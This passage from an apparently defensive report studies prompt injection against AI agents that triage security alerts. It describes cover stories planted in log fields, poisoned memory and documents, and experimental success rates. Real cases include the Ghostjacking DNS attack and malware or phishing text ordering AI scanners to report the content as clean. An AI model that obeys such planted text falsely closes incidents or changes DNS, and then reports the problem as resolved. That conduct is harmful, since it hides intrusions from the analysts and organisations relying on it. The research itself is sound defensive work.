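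In a related chat test, absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones, but rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The models apparently treated the text as their own earlier conclusions, so they didn't examine the argument. The models were from 2025, and none of the tests involved security alerts. In a SOC, the equivalent would be a log field containing text that reads like the agent's own unfinished notes and already concludes that the alert is harmless.

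### Cover stories

The text in the stolen-session example only offers an innocent reason for the export. It contains no instructions or imitated markers, and it isn't presented as coming from the SOC. The model can correctly recognise the text as part of a command line and still mistakenly accept the claim as fact.

An agent told to treat fields as data can still be misled by a cover story, because a cover story is data, and triage consists of drawing conclusions from data. For example, an attacker can put a ticket number in a command line. A good investigator would notice that detail and could find it plausible, because honest engineers put ticket numbers there too.

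In Canale's experiment, a model closed some alerts because of text written by an attacker, even though its prompt told it to treat every field value as untrusted data and never as an instruction. A second model played the attacker. It wrote text into fields that an intruder would control, received only the verdict, and could then try again. The texts that got alerts closed were explanations. One program's name described an authorised debugging session, one command line resembled a routine health check, and a third text cited a maintenance ticket to justify emergency access. Most attempts failed, usually with the first model calling the alert malicious.

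The same prompt included a warning to the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, such as on-call engineers using emergency access during incidents. The warning is sensible, since an agent without it would probably escalate far too much. But an attacker can imitate this kind of situation with a cover story about an emergency fix.

Pasquini and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fault diagnosis. All ten standard injection texts they tried failed, but a false explanation of the fault, paired with a harmful repair, usually succeeded. It did so even in a user-name field, where a sentence about server software made no sense. An attacker who wants an alert closed may need only the false explanation, because a triage agent is supposed to close an alert when it finds a harmless cause.

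A rule against cover stories would have to limit how much weight the agent gives a claim. For example, the rule could let the agent use a claim in an attacker-writable field as evidence of an attack, but require confirmation from a record outside the attacker's control before the agent uses the claim to close the case. This is harder to follow than a rule against obeying instructions, because the agent has to know who can write to each field and where to find a record that can confirm the claim.

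### From verdict to closure

Suppose the agent accepts the emergency fix and judges the alert benign with enough confidence for an automatic closure. Using its ordinary permissions, it then edits the case:

| Field | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Status | Closed |
| Disposition | Benign positive |
| Resolution note | "The on-call database engineer exported customer records as part of an approved emergency fix. This fits her role and on-call duties. No further action needed." |

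The intruder claimed that the fix was approved, and the agent has recorded the approval as a finding. The note leaves out the unfamiliar address and the fact that the only source for the approval was the command line.

The true details make the note more convincing. The intruder didn't have to supply the engineer's role or her place on the rota, because the agent looked them up. Pasquini and colleagues saw the same behavior in their agents. After accepting a false explanation, one agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker's text hadn't included, and added it to the diagnosis. They warn that such details can make a human reviewer less suspicious as well.

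### Notes, documents and memory

The resolution note can also mislead later investigations. If the intruder returns the next night, an agent searching closed cases for similar alerts may find the note and treat it as a precedent. The SOC's own agent has now repeated the attacker's claim in a field the attacker can't write to directly, so a rule that treats only log fields as untrusted would miss it.

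An attacker can also reach an agent by filing a ticket. Pasquini and colleagues describe IT agents that start work when a user files one, so an attacker can choose both the wording and the timing. In the example, the intruder holds the engineer's session and might be able to open the emergency ticket before running the command. An agent that checked only whether the ticket existed would find it, so the agent also has to check who approved the ticket.

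Some agents also search a store of documents and add the closest matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the engineer can edit her team's page on emergency procedures, the intruder can too, and could list exports of the customer table there as routine. The edit affects the agent only if its search retrieves that page. Logs can also reach the prompt through retrieval. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested planted log text against a SOC summariser that uses this method.

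An agent may also keep a memory of past cases. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) added 20 false records of serious attacks to the history file that a network-monitoring agent used to tune its settings. This was enough to manipulate the agent without changing its program. But the file was edited by hand, which an outsider normally can't do, and the false records reported attacks rather than making real ones look harmless.

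A more realistic intruder would have to get the agent itself to store the false lesson. After the stolen-session case, for example, the agent might record that this engineer's night-time exports are harmless. Neither Canale nor Pandey and Bhujang tested whether one false closure makes the next more likely. If it does, the intruder could leave out the cover story the second time, and the new alert would contain no planted text.

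## How often does the manipulation succeed in tests?

In the test that most resembles a working SOC, an attacker who could keep retrying got Gemini 4 to close 4 of the 24 attacks it had otherwise kept open. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 15 of 27. Other researchers have measured success rates from 0% to 100%, but most used older models, and several counted something other than a closed alert, such as a misleading summary or a harmful command.

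### Ready-made orders against 2026 models

Canale tested Gemini 4 and flash-lite in two ways on the simulated company. In the simpler test, the attacker put a fixed set of texts into fields that an intruder can write to, including command lines, program paths and the reasons people give for using emergency access. Most of the texts were orders, such as to classify the alert as benign or to turn off alerting. Canale generated each simulated period twice from the same random seed, once with the texts and once without, and compared the two verdicts on each attack.

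The planted orders almost never worked. When half of the writable fields carried them, flash-lite read them in 13 attacks and Gemini 4 in 7, but neither model closed an attack because of them. Canale then filled every writable field in the attacks' own events with orders. Gemini 4 still closed no attacks because of them. Flash-lite closed one, but the orders also led it to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed, so an intruder would have done slightly worse by planting them than by planting nothing.

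These samples are small. All seven attacks on Gemini 4 failed, but a trick that works one time in four would still fail seven times in a row about 13% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out a modest success rate. About 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway, so a single extra closure is hard to interpret.

### An attacker who learns the verdict and tries again

For the harder test, Canale used 46 attacks from three simulated periods. In each attack, the intruder could write to at least one field. Flash-lite acted as the attacker and had up to eight attempts per attack, with only the verdict as feedback. To limit the cost, Canale stopped the Gemini 4 run after 28 attacks and allowed four attempts on each. The texts that worked gave false, innocent explanations for the intruder's activity.

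| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Left for the attacker to try | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | not tested |
| Closed under a stricter closing rule | 8 (30%) within eight | 2 (8%) within four |

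The stricter rule raised the confidence needed to close an alert from 0.7 to 0.9 and kept any alert open if the detection software had given it a very high risk score.

The percentages exclude attacks that the model closed before the attacker had planted anything, because manipulation didn't cause those mistakes. If Canale had counted them, flash-lite's rate would have been 34 of 46, or 74%, but the attacker would have had no part in more than half of those 34 closures.

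*LogJack* tested whether planted log text makes an agent run commands. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a dangerous command in 15.6% of the trials with planted text and in 18% of the trials with harmless logs. Without a correction for the rate on harmless logs, the 15.6% would overstate the attack's effect.

Canale's counts also separate honest mistakes from manipulation. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks through honest mistakes and another 15 because of manipulation, leaving 12 open. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 through honest mistakes and another 4 because of manipulation, leaving 20 open. Honest mistakes therefore caused at least half of the wrongful closures with each model, and a SOC that worried only about manipulation would overlook them.

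With so few attacks, Gemini 4's true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 37%, and flash-lite's between 35% and 75%. Chance may also explain some of Gemini 4's four closures, because the model doesn't always give the same verdict on the same alert.

Retrying helped the attacker less than expected. Flash-lite closed 56% of the attacks within eight attempts, and Gemini 4 closed 17% within four, all on the first attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success as the first, those figures would have been about 87% and about 50%. The likely reason is that some alerts are so ambiguous that almost any plausible excuse works, while others contain evidence that none of the attacker's excuses could explain. Failed attempts could also hurt the attacker, since 85% of the attempts on flash-lite and 81% of those on Gemini 4 ended with the model calling the activity malicious.

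A real intruder rarely learns the agent's verdict, so the first-attempt figures of 22% and 17% are probably the better guide to a single intrusion. The retry figures are more relevant to an attacker who buys the same product and practises on it, or who infers from continued access that nobody has reacted. But Canale's attacker was a small, cheap model with a limited budget, and a stronger model or an experienced person might write more convincing stories.

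Texts written to manipulate one model also work on another to some extent. Canale replayed the 227 texts the attacker had written against the two Gemini models on Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained on the simulated company's own labelled alerts. That model closed the attack in 28% of trials with no planted text, 28% with the ready-made orders and 36–40% with the cover stories. A version with additional reinforcement learning closed it in 15% of trials with no planted text and 13–21% with planted text. But when the attacker could pick the best text for each attack, this version closed 11 of 34 attacks, compared with 5 without any text.

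Canale also attacked a complete system, in which fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and Gemini 4 judged the rest. Only seven attacks suited the test, and the attacker had four rounds of feedback on each. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them. Both of those attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach, so both stayed in the analysts' queue. An eighth attack isn't counted because, when Canale scored it again, Gemini 4 closed the alert even without planted text.

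### Single log entries and a 2024 model

Pandey and Bhujang used a larger sample and a simpler task. They generated log entries for common attacks, such as SQL injection and attempts to sign in with stolen passwords, and added the planted text to one randomly chosen writable field. GPT-4o-mini read each entry separately, with no search tools and no background on the people or machines involved. Each combination of planted text, defence and task used 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

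The two most successful kinds of text were false claims of authority and imitations of the system's own format. The table shows the share of attacks that the model labelled benign and the share for which it wrote a distorted summary.

| Defence | Authority: labelled benign | Imitation: labelled benign | Authority: distorted summary | Imitation: distorted summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% |
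| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Marked fields and a fixed output format | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

Pandey and Bhujang give no results for the same attacks without planted text, so their rates lack the correction that Canale made. The planted texts that failed offer a rough substitute. Those that gave plain orders got none of the 120 attacks labelled benign under any defence. If GPT-4o-mini often mislabelled these attacks unaided, it would have labelled some of them benign here too, unless the orders made the model more likely to flag them. The planted text therefore probably caused most of the 68%.

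The defences helped, but adding more of them didn't steadily improve the labels. The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be noise. The rise to 33% with a fixed output format is less likely to be. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two labels makes doubtful cases more likely to be labelled benign, but they say the format also allows a third label, "suspicious", so this explanation doesn't quite fit.

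Partial successes, in which the agent downgraded an alert instead of labelling it benign, stayed below 8% in every labelling test. These tests asked only for a label on a single log entry. A real case has a separate severity field that an agent may be able to edit, and the tests are a poor guide to how often an attacker could get that field lowered.

The summaries were much easier to distort. Even though the fixed format limited the model to prepared wordings, imitation made it choose one that favoured the attacker 38% of the time. When Pandey and Bhujang asked for a recommended response, claimed authority led the model to advise against acting on 34% of attacks when no defences were used and 20% under the fixed format. The corresponding figures for imitation were 39% and 10%. An attacker may not need a false verdict if an analyst reads only the summary or follows the recommendation.

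Rates like these can go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on published results from earlier models. It predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time without defences, but GPT-4o-mini never followed one when labelling attacks. Current models may differ just as much from GPT-4o-mini.

### Strict and casual requests

An analyst's choice of words can matter as much as the attacker's. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima described tests of an agent that investigates computers after a suspected break-in. The agent collected evidence through Velociraptor, which gathers files and settings from machines across a network.

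The attacker had already broken into a Windows computer and created a scheduled task, an entry that tells Windows to start a program at set times. Text planted in that entry imitated the end of the collected data, claimed an administrator's authority and told the agent to report that it had found no threat.

Nakajima tested four models from 2025 with four requests, ranging from a strict one that required answers in a fixed JSON structure to a casual one that asked for a sentence or so. Each combination ran 50 times, for 800 trials in total.

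| Request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 flash-lite | Gemini 2.5 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual question | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

Changing only the request made Qwen3-235B go from never hiding the threat to always hiding it. Nakajima credits the first request's strict format for the better result, because it left little room for the answer that the attacker dictated.

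The format may explain only part of the difference, for two reasons. First, the strict request also told the agent what to look for, including odd file paths and programs with unusually high privileges, while the casual one only asked whether anything looked suspicious. A list of things to check may help a model resist manipulation whatever format it answers in. Second, the planted text dictated a plain sentence, which doesn't fit a JSON structure. An attacker who knew the structure could dictate a verdict of "harmless" in the right format, which might work better. Manipulation can still succeed fairly often with a fixed format, as Pandey and Bhujang's 33% result shows.

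Less formal requests didn't always increase the risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash hid the threat in 34% of brief reviews but in none of the casual ones. Nakajima doesn't explain the difference.

### High rates that cover several aims

In work presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Karanjai and colleagues reported the highest average success rate, 83.4% across three commercial models. The rate was 88.2% in the best case for the attacker. Their collection has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them with planted text. Attacks that split the planted text across several entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. With input filters, a hardened prompt and output checks all in place, 8.4% of attacks still worked.

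These averages cover four aims: hiding an attack, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Only the first resembles tricking an agent into closing an incident. A manipulation that makes the model print something odd counts as much as one that hides an intrusion, so the 83.4% figure doesn't measure the share of intrusions an attacker could conceal.

Emerging Evaluations Project asked five small open models to summarise logs and counted a success when the summary gave the attacker's contact details as the place to report the incident. This outcome is further removed from closure than a changed verdict would be. The manipulation succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

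The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time when the summariser had ten log entries available, one of them planted. With 50 entries it never succeeded, even though the planted entry reached the model in every run. In some other set-ups with larger collections, the search step never selected the planted entry, so those runs did not test the model's resistance to it. A triage agent usually looks at a narrow set of events around one alert, which is closer to the ten-entry condition. Canale's models, for example, received at most 25 events.

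Seymour, who works at Salesforce, passed planted text through a production SIEM to the agents built on it and presented the results at DEF CON 34. These tests are more realistic than the ones with simulated logs. The published abstract lists suppressed detections among the possible effects but gives no success rates.

### Tests that count actions

*LogJack* tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them. It counted an attack as successful when the first dangerous command an agent ran was exactly the planted one. It tested each of eight models five times on each of 32 planted texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, ran it in 86.2% of trials. The rates for the other six models ranged from 8.8% to 53.8%.

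Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything cut the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command 30% of the time. A SOC can give this instruction to an agent that only advises, but not to one whose job includes closing alerts, because closing is the action the attacker wants.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) measured how often agents that manage computer networks chose an unsafe action after reading planted text. With no defences, three models did so in 82.5% of 240 runs. The rate fell to 25.6% with a safety warning in the prompt, 18.3% with the untrusted data marked, and 10% with a second pass by a language model. As in Pandey and Bhujang's results, the simplest defence greatly reduced the failures, but the rest were hard to eliminate.

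In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let agents isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts during simulated intrusions. Barnes ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 through 40 incidents each. The agents acted too readily, taking at least one wrong containment step in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. They often did so before they had checked reliable evidence about the target.

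Planted text changed some of these actions. Agents used details that appeared only in the attacker's text, such as a computer's name, in 15–25% of incidents when the text suited the investigation and in 0–7% when it was an obvious order. Barnes and Canale both found that planted text works better when it fits the situation than when it is a blunt command.

In *OpenSec*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, and the scoring has no penalty for leaving an intrusion uncontained. The results therefore don't show that agents lean towards caution and so rarely let attacks through. An agent with powerful tools can overreact to one alert and wrongly close another.

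### Why the rates disagree

The choice of model explains part of the spread. In *LogJack*, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 86.2% across eight models given the same logs and instructions. But results for the same model can also vary widely between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in *LogJack*, but SC Media reports that another planted-log attack succeeded against it 90% of the time when it was running inside the coding tool Claude Code. In that attack, the researchers got their text into the logs by triggering an error at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors.

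VentureBeat describes a similar contrast in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. A claim that a model resists injection therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the number of attempts.

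Developers' figures for later models can look much lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, with average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for instructions hidden in material such as emails, web pages and files. OpenAI used an automated attacker that it had trained to find weaknesses, so the low rates probably aren't due to weak attacks.

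The low numbers and Canale's 17% may both be right because they measure different things. OpenAI measured resistance to hidden instructions, and a model that ignores those can still be misled by a cover story. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes the same gap in current defences, which are designed on the assumption that an injection arrives as an instruction. A SOC therefore can't use a general injection score to estimate how often its triage agent would close a real attack.

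False claims don't always work either. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which false comments that code had already been audited didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight models that review code for security flaws. A plausible reason is that a code reviewer has the whole program and can check it for flaws regardless of the comments. A triage agent sees only traces of what happened, and whether the activity was legitimate often depends on a fact outside the logs, such as whether a manager approved it. That leaves gaps that a cover story can fill. This explanation would also fit Canale's finding that manipulation worked on the first attempt for some attacks and never worked for others, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

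Success also depends on the attacker's effort. Canale tested ready-made orders and retried cover stories on the same two models with the same instructions. The success rate rose from almost zero with the orders to 17% and 56% with the cover stories. A vendor that tests its agent only against known injection phrases will probably get a reassuring result, even if the agent would fail against a patient attacker.

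### From a false verdict to a closed case

Most of these experiments measured only the model's answer. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, GPT-4o-mini had no access to a case system, and Nakajima scored what the agent told the analyst. Canale applied a closing rule to each verdict, but this closed cases only in the simulation's own records. *LogJack*, *NetInjectBench* and *OpenSec* counted actions, but closing a case was not among them.

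A false verdict won't always close the alert, because some products do so only when the agent is highly confident. Canale's stricter rule worked similarly and roughly halved the attacker's successes against both models.

A test that records only "malicious" or "benign" can also understate the damage, because it would miss other changes made by an agent with editing rights. The agent might keep a case open but lower its severity, merge it into an unrelated one or write a misleading note. To measure these changes, researchers would have to connect an agent to a working case system, run the same attacks with and without planted text, and compare every field of the resulting records.

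## What has been shown on real products and seen in real attacks?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attacker's text causing an AI agent to close a real incident in a working SOC. But since June 2025, researchers have found malware and phishing emails in which attackers included text meant to influence AI security tools. Researchers have also manipulated AI agents using logs from widely used commercial software. Those agents wrote false summaries or made harmful changes but did not close any cases.

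### False details in log summaries

In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (September 2025), SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, showed that an attacker needs little access. In the first test, the researcher put an instruction in the user agent of a request to a web server. It asked for any summary of the log to give a false network address and not mention the change. A language model whose prompt described it as a SOC assistant then summarised the log line and gave the false address as the source. The instruction also worked when it was in the requested web address. A second model followed the instruction when it was in the user name of a failed sign-in over SSH, a common way to control a server remotely.

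The summaries also left out the planted text. An analyst who read only the summary would have seen no sign of tampering, although the log still contained both the real address and the instruction.

LevelBlue held back a third test while it dealt with the vendor, and revealed in 2026 that the vendor was Microsoft. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* uses failed sign-ins to a Windows computer. Anyone who can reach the computer can cause these without an account, and Windows logs the user name and domain typed at each attempt. The documented limit for the user name was 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 in each field. The researcher split an instruction across the two fields, and the model's summary then named a payroll computer as the source and recommended investigating the false address. A real attacker could use this to keep analysts busy with the payroll computer while the attack continued elsewhere.

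Microsoft's security response team decided that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The researcher had asked about the length of the fields that Windows logs and hadn't tested Sentinel, Defender or Microsoft's triage agent, so we can't tell from the decision how well those products resist planted text. Shorter fields would have helped only a little, because the web standard sets no maximum length for a user agent.

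LevelBlue writes that attackers could use the same method to hide attacks altogether, but its examples only change details. Each example shows one successful response, without a success rate. A changed detail could still contribute to a false closure. If a second agent worked from the summary and searched the SIEM for the false address, it would probably find nothing. The agents in ALERT-BENCH closed far more attacks after empty searches. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

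Sygnia, an incident-response company, tried to hide the attack itself by manipulating the AI summaries that detection products show to SOC analysts. In the example Nakajima reproduces, a command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, downloads the password-stealing tool Mimikatz. Comments follow the command. PowerShell ignores them, but a model reads them, and they present the situation as an exercise in writing a summary that overlooks the obvious signs of attack. Sygnia reported that such comments did manipulate the summaries. The raw log would still be on the analyst's screen, so the trick depends on the analyst trusting the summary enough not to read the log.

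### Ghostjacking

Tenet, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue AI agents, presented the most damaging demonstration at the DEF CON hacker conference on 9 August 2026. It tested general-purpose agents such as Cursor and Claude Code rather than triage agents. These agents mostly help programmers, and Tenet gave them access to a company's systems.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the main attack in most detail. The attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks. Cloudflare logs the request word for word, including a user-agent string written to look like a scanner's report of a fault in the target company's domain settings. When someone later asks the AI agent to review the blocked requests, it tries to fix the false fault by changing the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers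 where to find its machines. The attacker can then receive the company's web traffic and email.

The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. This resembles an induced closure, because planted text led the agent to falsely say that a security problem was over. But the harm came from the DNS change, and Tenet didn't show the agent closing a case. If a SOC's agent could edit both network settings and cases, it might record the same false claim as the resolution note.

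Tenet also attacked Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect logs and error reports from software. Companies often leave a Datadog key exposed in their web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. An attacker can use one to submit a fake urgent alert. Claude Code read the alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

The Sentry attack matters more for triage because it involved two agents. Tenet submitted a false error report containing a false fix. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, presented the fix as its own finding, and a coding agent acted on it and ran the attacker's program. An agent that closes incidents could have the same weakness if it takes requests from other agents, as ServiceNow's can when the customer allows it. It would receive the attacker's claim as another agent's conclusion, with no sign that an attacker wrote it.

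PointGuard AI notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. It is unclear how many companies are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This figure seems to be based on the share that use the services at all (42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog). Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

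Tenet told the three companies about the attacks in June and said everything fixable had a fix before the talk. It also said the platforms acknowledge that they can't close the underlying gap themselves. The platforms have to log what an attacker sends, and the customer decides what the agent reading those logs may do.

### Planted text in malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt by a malware author to influence an AI analyst. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. The program, which its author apparently named Skynet, contained text ordering the AI to forget all earlier instructions and answer that there was no malware.

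The order failed when Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models carried on with their analysis. The program also looked unfinished. For example, it read private files from the victim's computer but only printed their contents. Check Point could only guess why the author had included the order, which may have been an experiment or a joke.

A year later, similar text appeared in more serious malware. The Hades campaign hid malicious code in software packages that developers download, mostly for scientific work and machine learning. StepSecurity, which protects software development systems, found text at the start of the malicious file telling any AI scanner to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. The campaign's planted text also mentioned nuclear and biological weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with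 fake nuclear weapon prompts*, this could trigger a model's safety rules and make it refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code.

The weapons text may have worked on at least one model. Anthropic's Claude stopped its analysis during testing by the security company Socket, according to *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (Report, 2026). This account is third-hand, since Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, was summarising Tom's Hardware. Defences that don't rely on a model, such as pattern-matching and behavioural rules, still work on such files, according to *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). The risk is greatest for a scanner that passes the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted.

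*macOS.Gaslight*, by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, describes another sample from the same period, a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages written to make an AI triage system abort or refuse. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the malware belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. It is a more worrying sign than Skynet because a capable attacker thought AI analysts were worth targeting.

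It isn't clear whether the fake messages ever fooled a model. *macOS.Gaslight* (Paganini, 2026) reports that static scanning engines, which check a file without running it, still didn't detect the malware in late June, about a month after someone uploaded it to VirusTotal. The missed detections don't show that the messages worked, because conventional engines don't interpret them as language.

In a SOC, the effect of a refusal depends on what the software does when it gets no verdict. If the software sends the alert to an analyst, the attacker has only drawn attention to the malware. If it takes a missing verdict to mean the file is harmless, it may close the alert even though the model never judged the file safe.

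### Planted text in phishing emails

Email may be the most direct way to make a product already on sale wrongly close an incident, because Microsoft's triage agent resolves reported emails that it judges harmless. The attempts researchers have described seem to target the scanners that check incoming mail. But if an employee reported one of these emails, the planted text could reach a triage agent too.

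One such email, sent on 6 September 2025, posed as an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports an analysis by StrongestLayer, an email security company. The message contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign, along with a ready-made assessment that described it as a routine, low-risk invoice notice. Its attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. StrongestLayer didn't report that any AI scanner had followed the hidden instructions.

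Direct orders like this seem to be rare. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, put them at less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. Attackers far more often add a large amount of harmless text that the recipient can't see. One fake cloud-storage notice contained an Adidas newsletter in zero-size text, and a fake health-insurance message contained a story in almost the same colour as the background. This filler makes the message look more like legitimate mail, which could change the verdict when the other evidence is weak. Unlike a cover story, it doesn't explain anything suspicious in the message.

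Sublime found both messages malicious. Wescott told IT Brew about "a few dozen" unique cases in a single week, but said the company hadn't seen the tactic work. Sublime also defines prompt injection broadly. Spammers were padding emails with innocent text to fool statistical filters long before language models, and some of the filler in these cases may still be meant for those filters. So the cases don't show how many attackers are deliberately targeting language models.

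*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign that is harder to explain as ordinary padding. The attackers hid text beneath a fake document-sharing notice. The text looked like data about the reader's open browser tabs, then continued in the first person, as though an AI assistant were describing how it used that data. Scholten and Filar, who also work at Sublime, think the attackers wanted the model to mistake the passage for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that this kind of imitation can be very effective, although they didn't test it on phishing. Part of the text may have had another purpose, such as tracking the phishing kit. Sublime's AI analyst still flagged the emails.

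These results probably make the defences look better than they are. Sublime sells the product that caught the emails, and it can only report the ones that somebody noticed. An email whose planted text completely fooled the product would have looked like any other harmless message.

### Why a real case might stay hidden

To confirm that planted text caused an agent to close a case, an investigator has to discover that the case contained a real attack, recover the text the agent read, and show that the agent would have reached a different verdict without it. The first step may be the hardest, because analysts have little reason to reopen a case marked as resolved.

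The company may still learn about the intrusion later, perhaps from a ransom note. Investigators will want to know how the intruder got in and what they took, but may not ask why an agent closed one alert several weeks earlier. By then, the company may have deleted the relevant logs. Even if investigators find out why, the company may be too embarrassed to publish it. A filing to a regulator usually focuses on the damage and wouldn't need to include it.

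The lack of public cases is reasonable evidence against thousands of induced closures a year, but weak evidence against a few dozen. Suppose that attackers induced 100 closures in a year and that each had a 2% chance of becoming public. Both numbers are invented, but they would leave a 13% chance that no case became public. With 20 induced closures, that chance would be 67%.

There may also be very few cases to find. In many products, a person or a playbook closes the incident, and an attacker who doesn't know whether a company uses a triage agent has less reason to write text aimed at one.

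But the known attempts may also be the easiest to recognise. An order to report no malware is obvious to anyone who reads the file, as is a newsletter hidden in a phishing email. The cover stories that worked against Gemini 4 in Canale's tests would be much harder to spot among ordinary log entries.

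## What does each kind of false change do to a case?

An agent that believes a cover story can help the intruder by closing the case, lowering its severity, merging it into a harmless one or recording a false reason. Closing the case stops the response most directly, but merging can be harder to undo, and a false reason can keep misleading people after someone has corrected the other fields.

In the stolen-session example, an intruder exports the customer table at 02:40 and claims in the command line that the export is part of an approved emergency fix. The SIEM raises a high-severity alert, a case opens, and the triage agent accepts the claim at 02:46. What happens next depends on which field the agent edits and which product holds the case.

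### Closing the case

A closed case leaves the queue of open work. Google Cloud explains that analysts using Google SecOps can still read the case, but they have to search for it or set the status filter to "Closed". According to Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements*, work counts as late only if the time runs out before the case closes. A case falsely closed after six minutes would therefore count as handled on time.

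The agent may act too late to stop the first notification. Microsoft lets a SOC email its staff about new incidents of a chosen severity, and that email could go out before the agent reaches a verdict. But whoever opens the incident would find it resolved, with a plausible reason attached, and might well decide not to investigate.

An intruder who gets away with one export will probably try another. If the same session copies a second table at 04:00, the new alert usually starts a new case. Google's *Configure alert grouping* describes this as the default, and Microsoft says that Defender doesn't reopen resolved incidents. A new case gives the SOC another chance to discover the intrusion, but the first alert stays in the closed case, so the next investigator may see only one odd export.

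Some products can reopen the old case instead. Palo Alto Networks' *How to resolve a case* describes a six-hour period in which Cortex can reopen a case with the status "Auto Resolved". The period starts with the last alert grouped into the case, so here it would end at 08:40. According to an answer to JohanBogema in *life of a case*, on the company's user forum, new alerts generally don't reopen cases that someone resolved by hand, for example as false positives, and may start a new case or remain outside any case. The last outcome suits the intruder best, because analysts who work through cases may never see the second alert.

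ServiceNow's *Reopen an alert* describes a similar choice in the settings of software for IT faults. When someone reopens an alert whose incident is already closed, the software can reopen the incident, create a new one or do nothing.

Official advice on these settings conflicts. Google recommends reopening a closed case when a new alert has the same grouping identifier from the system that raised it, partly to avoid duplicate cases. The Western Australian government's SOC (WA SOC) advises teams to always disable a similar setting in Sentinel. After a false closure, reopening the case shows the next investigator both exports and the agent's wrong explanation. Opening a new case is less likely to bias the investigator, but it hides the pattern. Nobody seems to have tested which option catches more intrusions.

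A person who spots the mistake can reopen the case, but this doesn't always restart the response. Splunk's *Re-open Resolved Incidents* gives users of its paging product five days to reopen a case, which restarts the escalation from the beginning and pages the people on call again. Atlassian also reruns its routing and escalation rules, with a "Reopened" label.

ServiceNow's security incidents are harder to reopen. Users replying to jorgevargas in *Is it possible to reopen a Security Incident Response (SIR) record?* advised against trying. Changing the status back doesn't restart the workflows that ended at closure, and many fields can stay locked. One user suggested opening a new incident and linking it to the old one. In the example, someone would then have to recreate any cancelled task, such as ending the engineer's stolen session.

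### Lowering the severity

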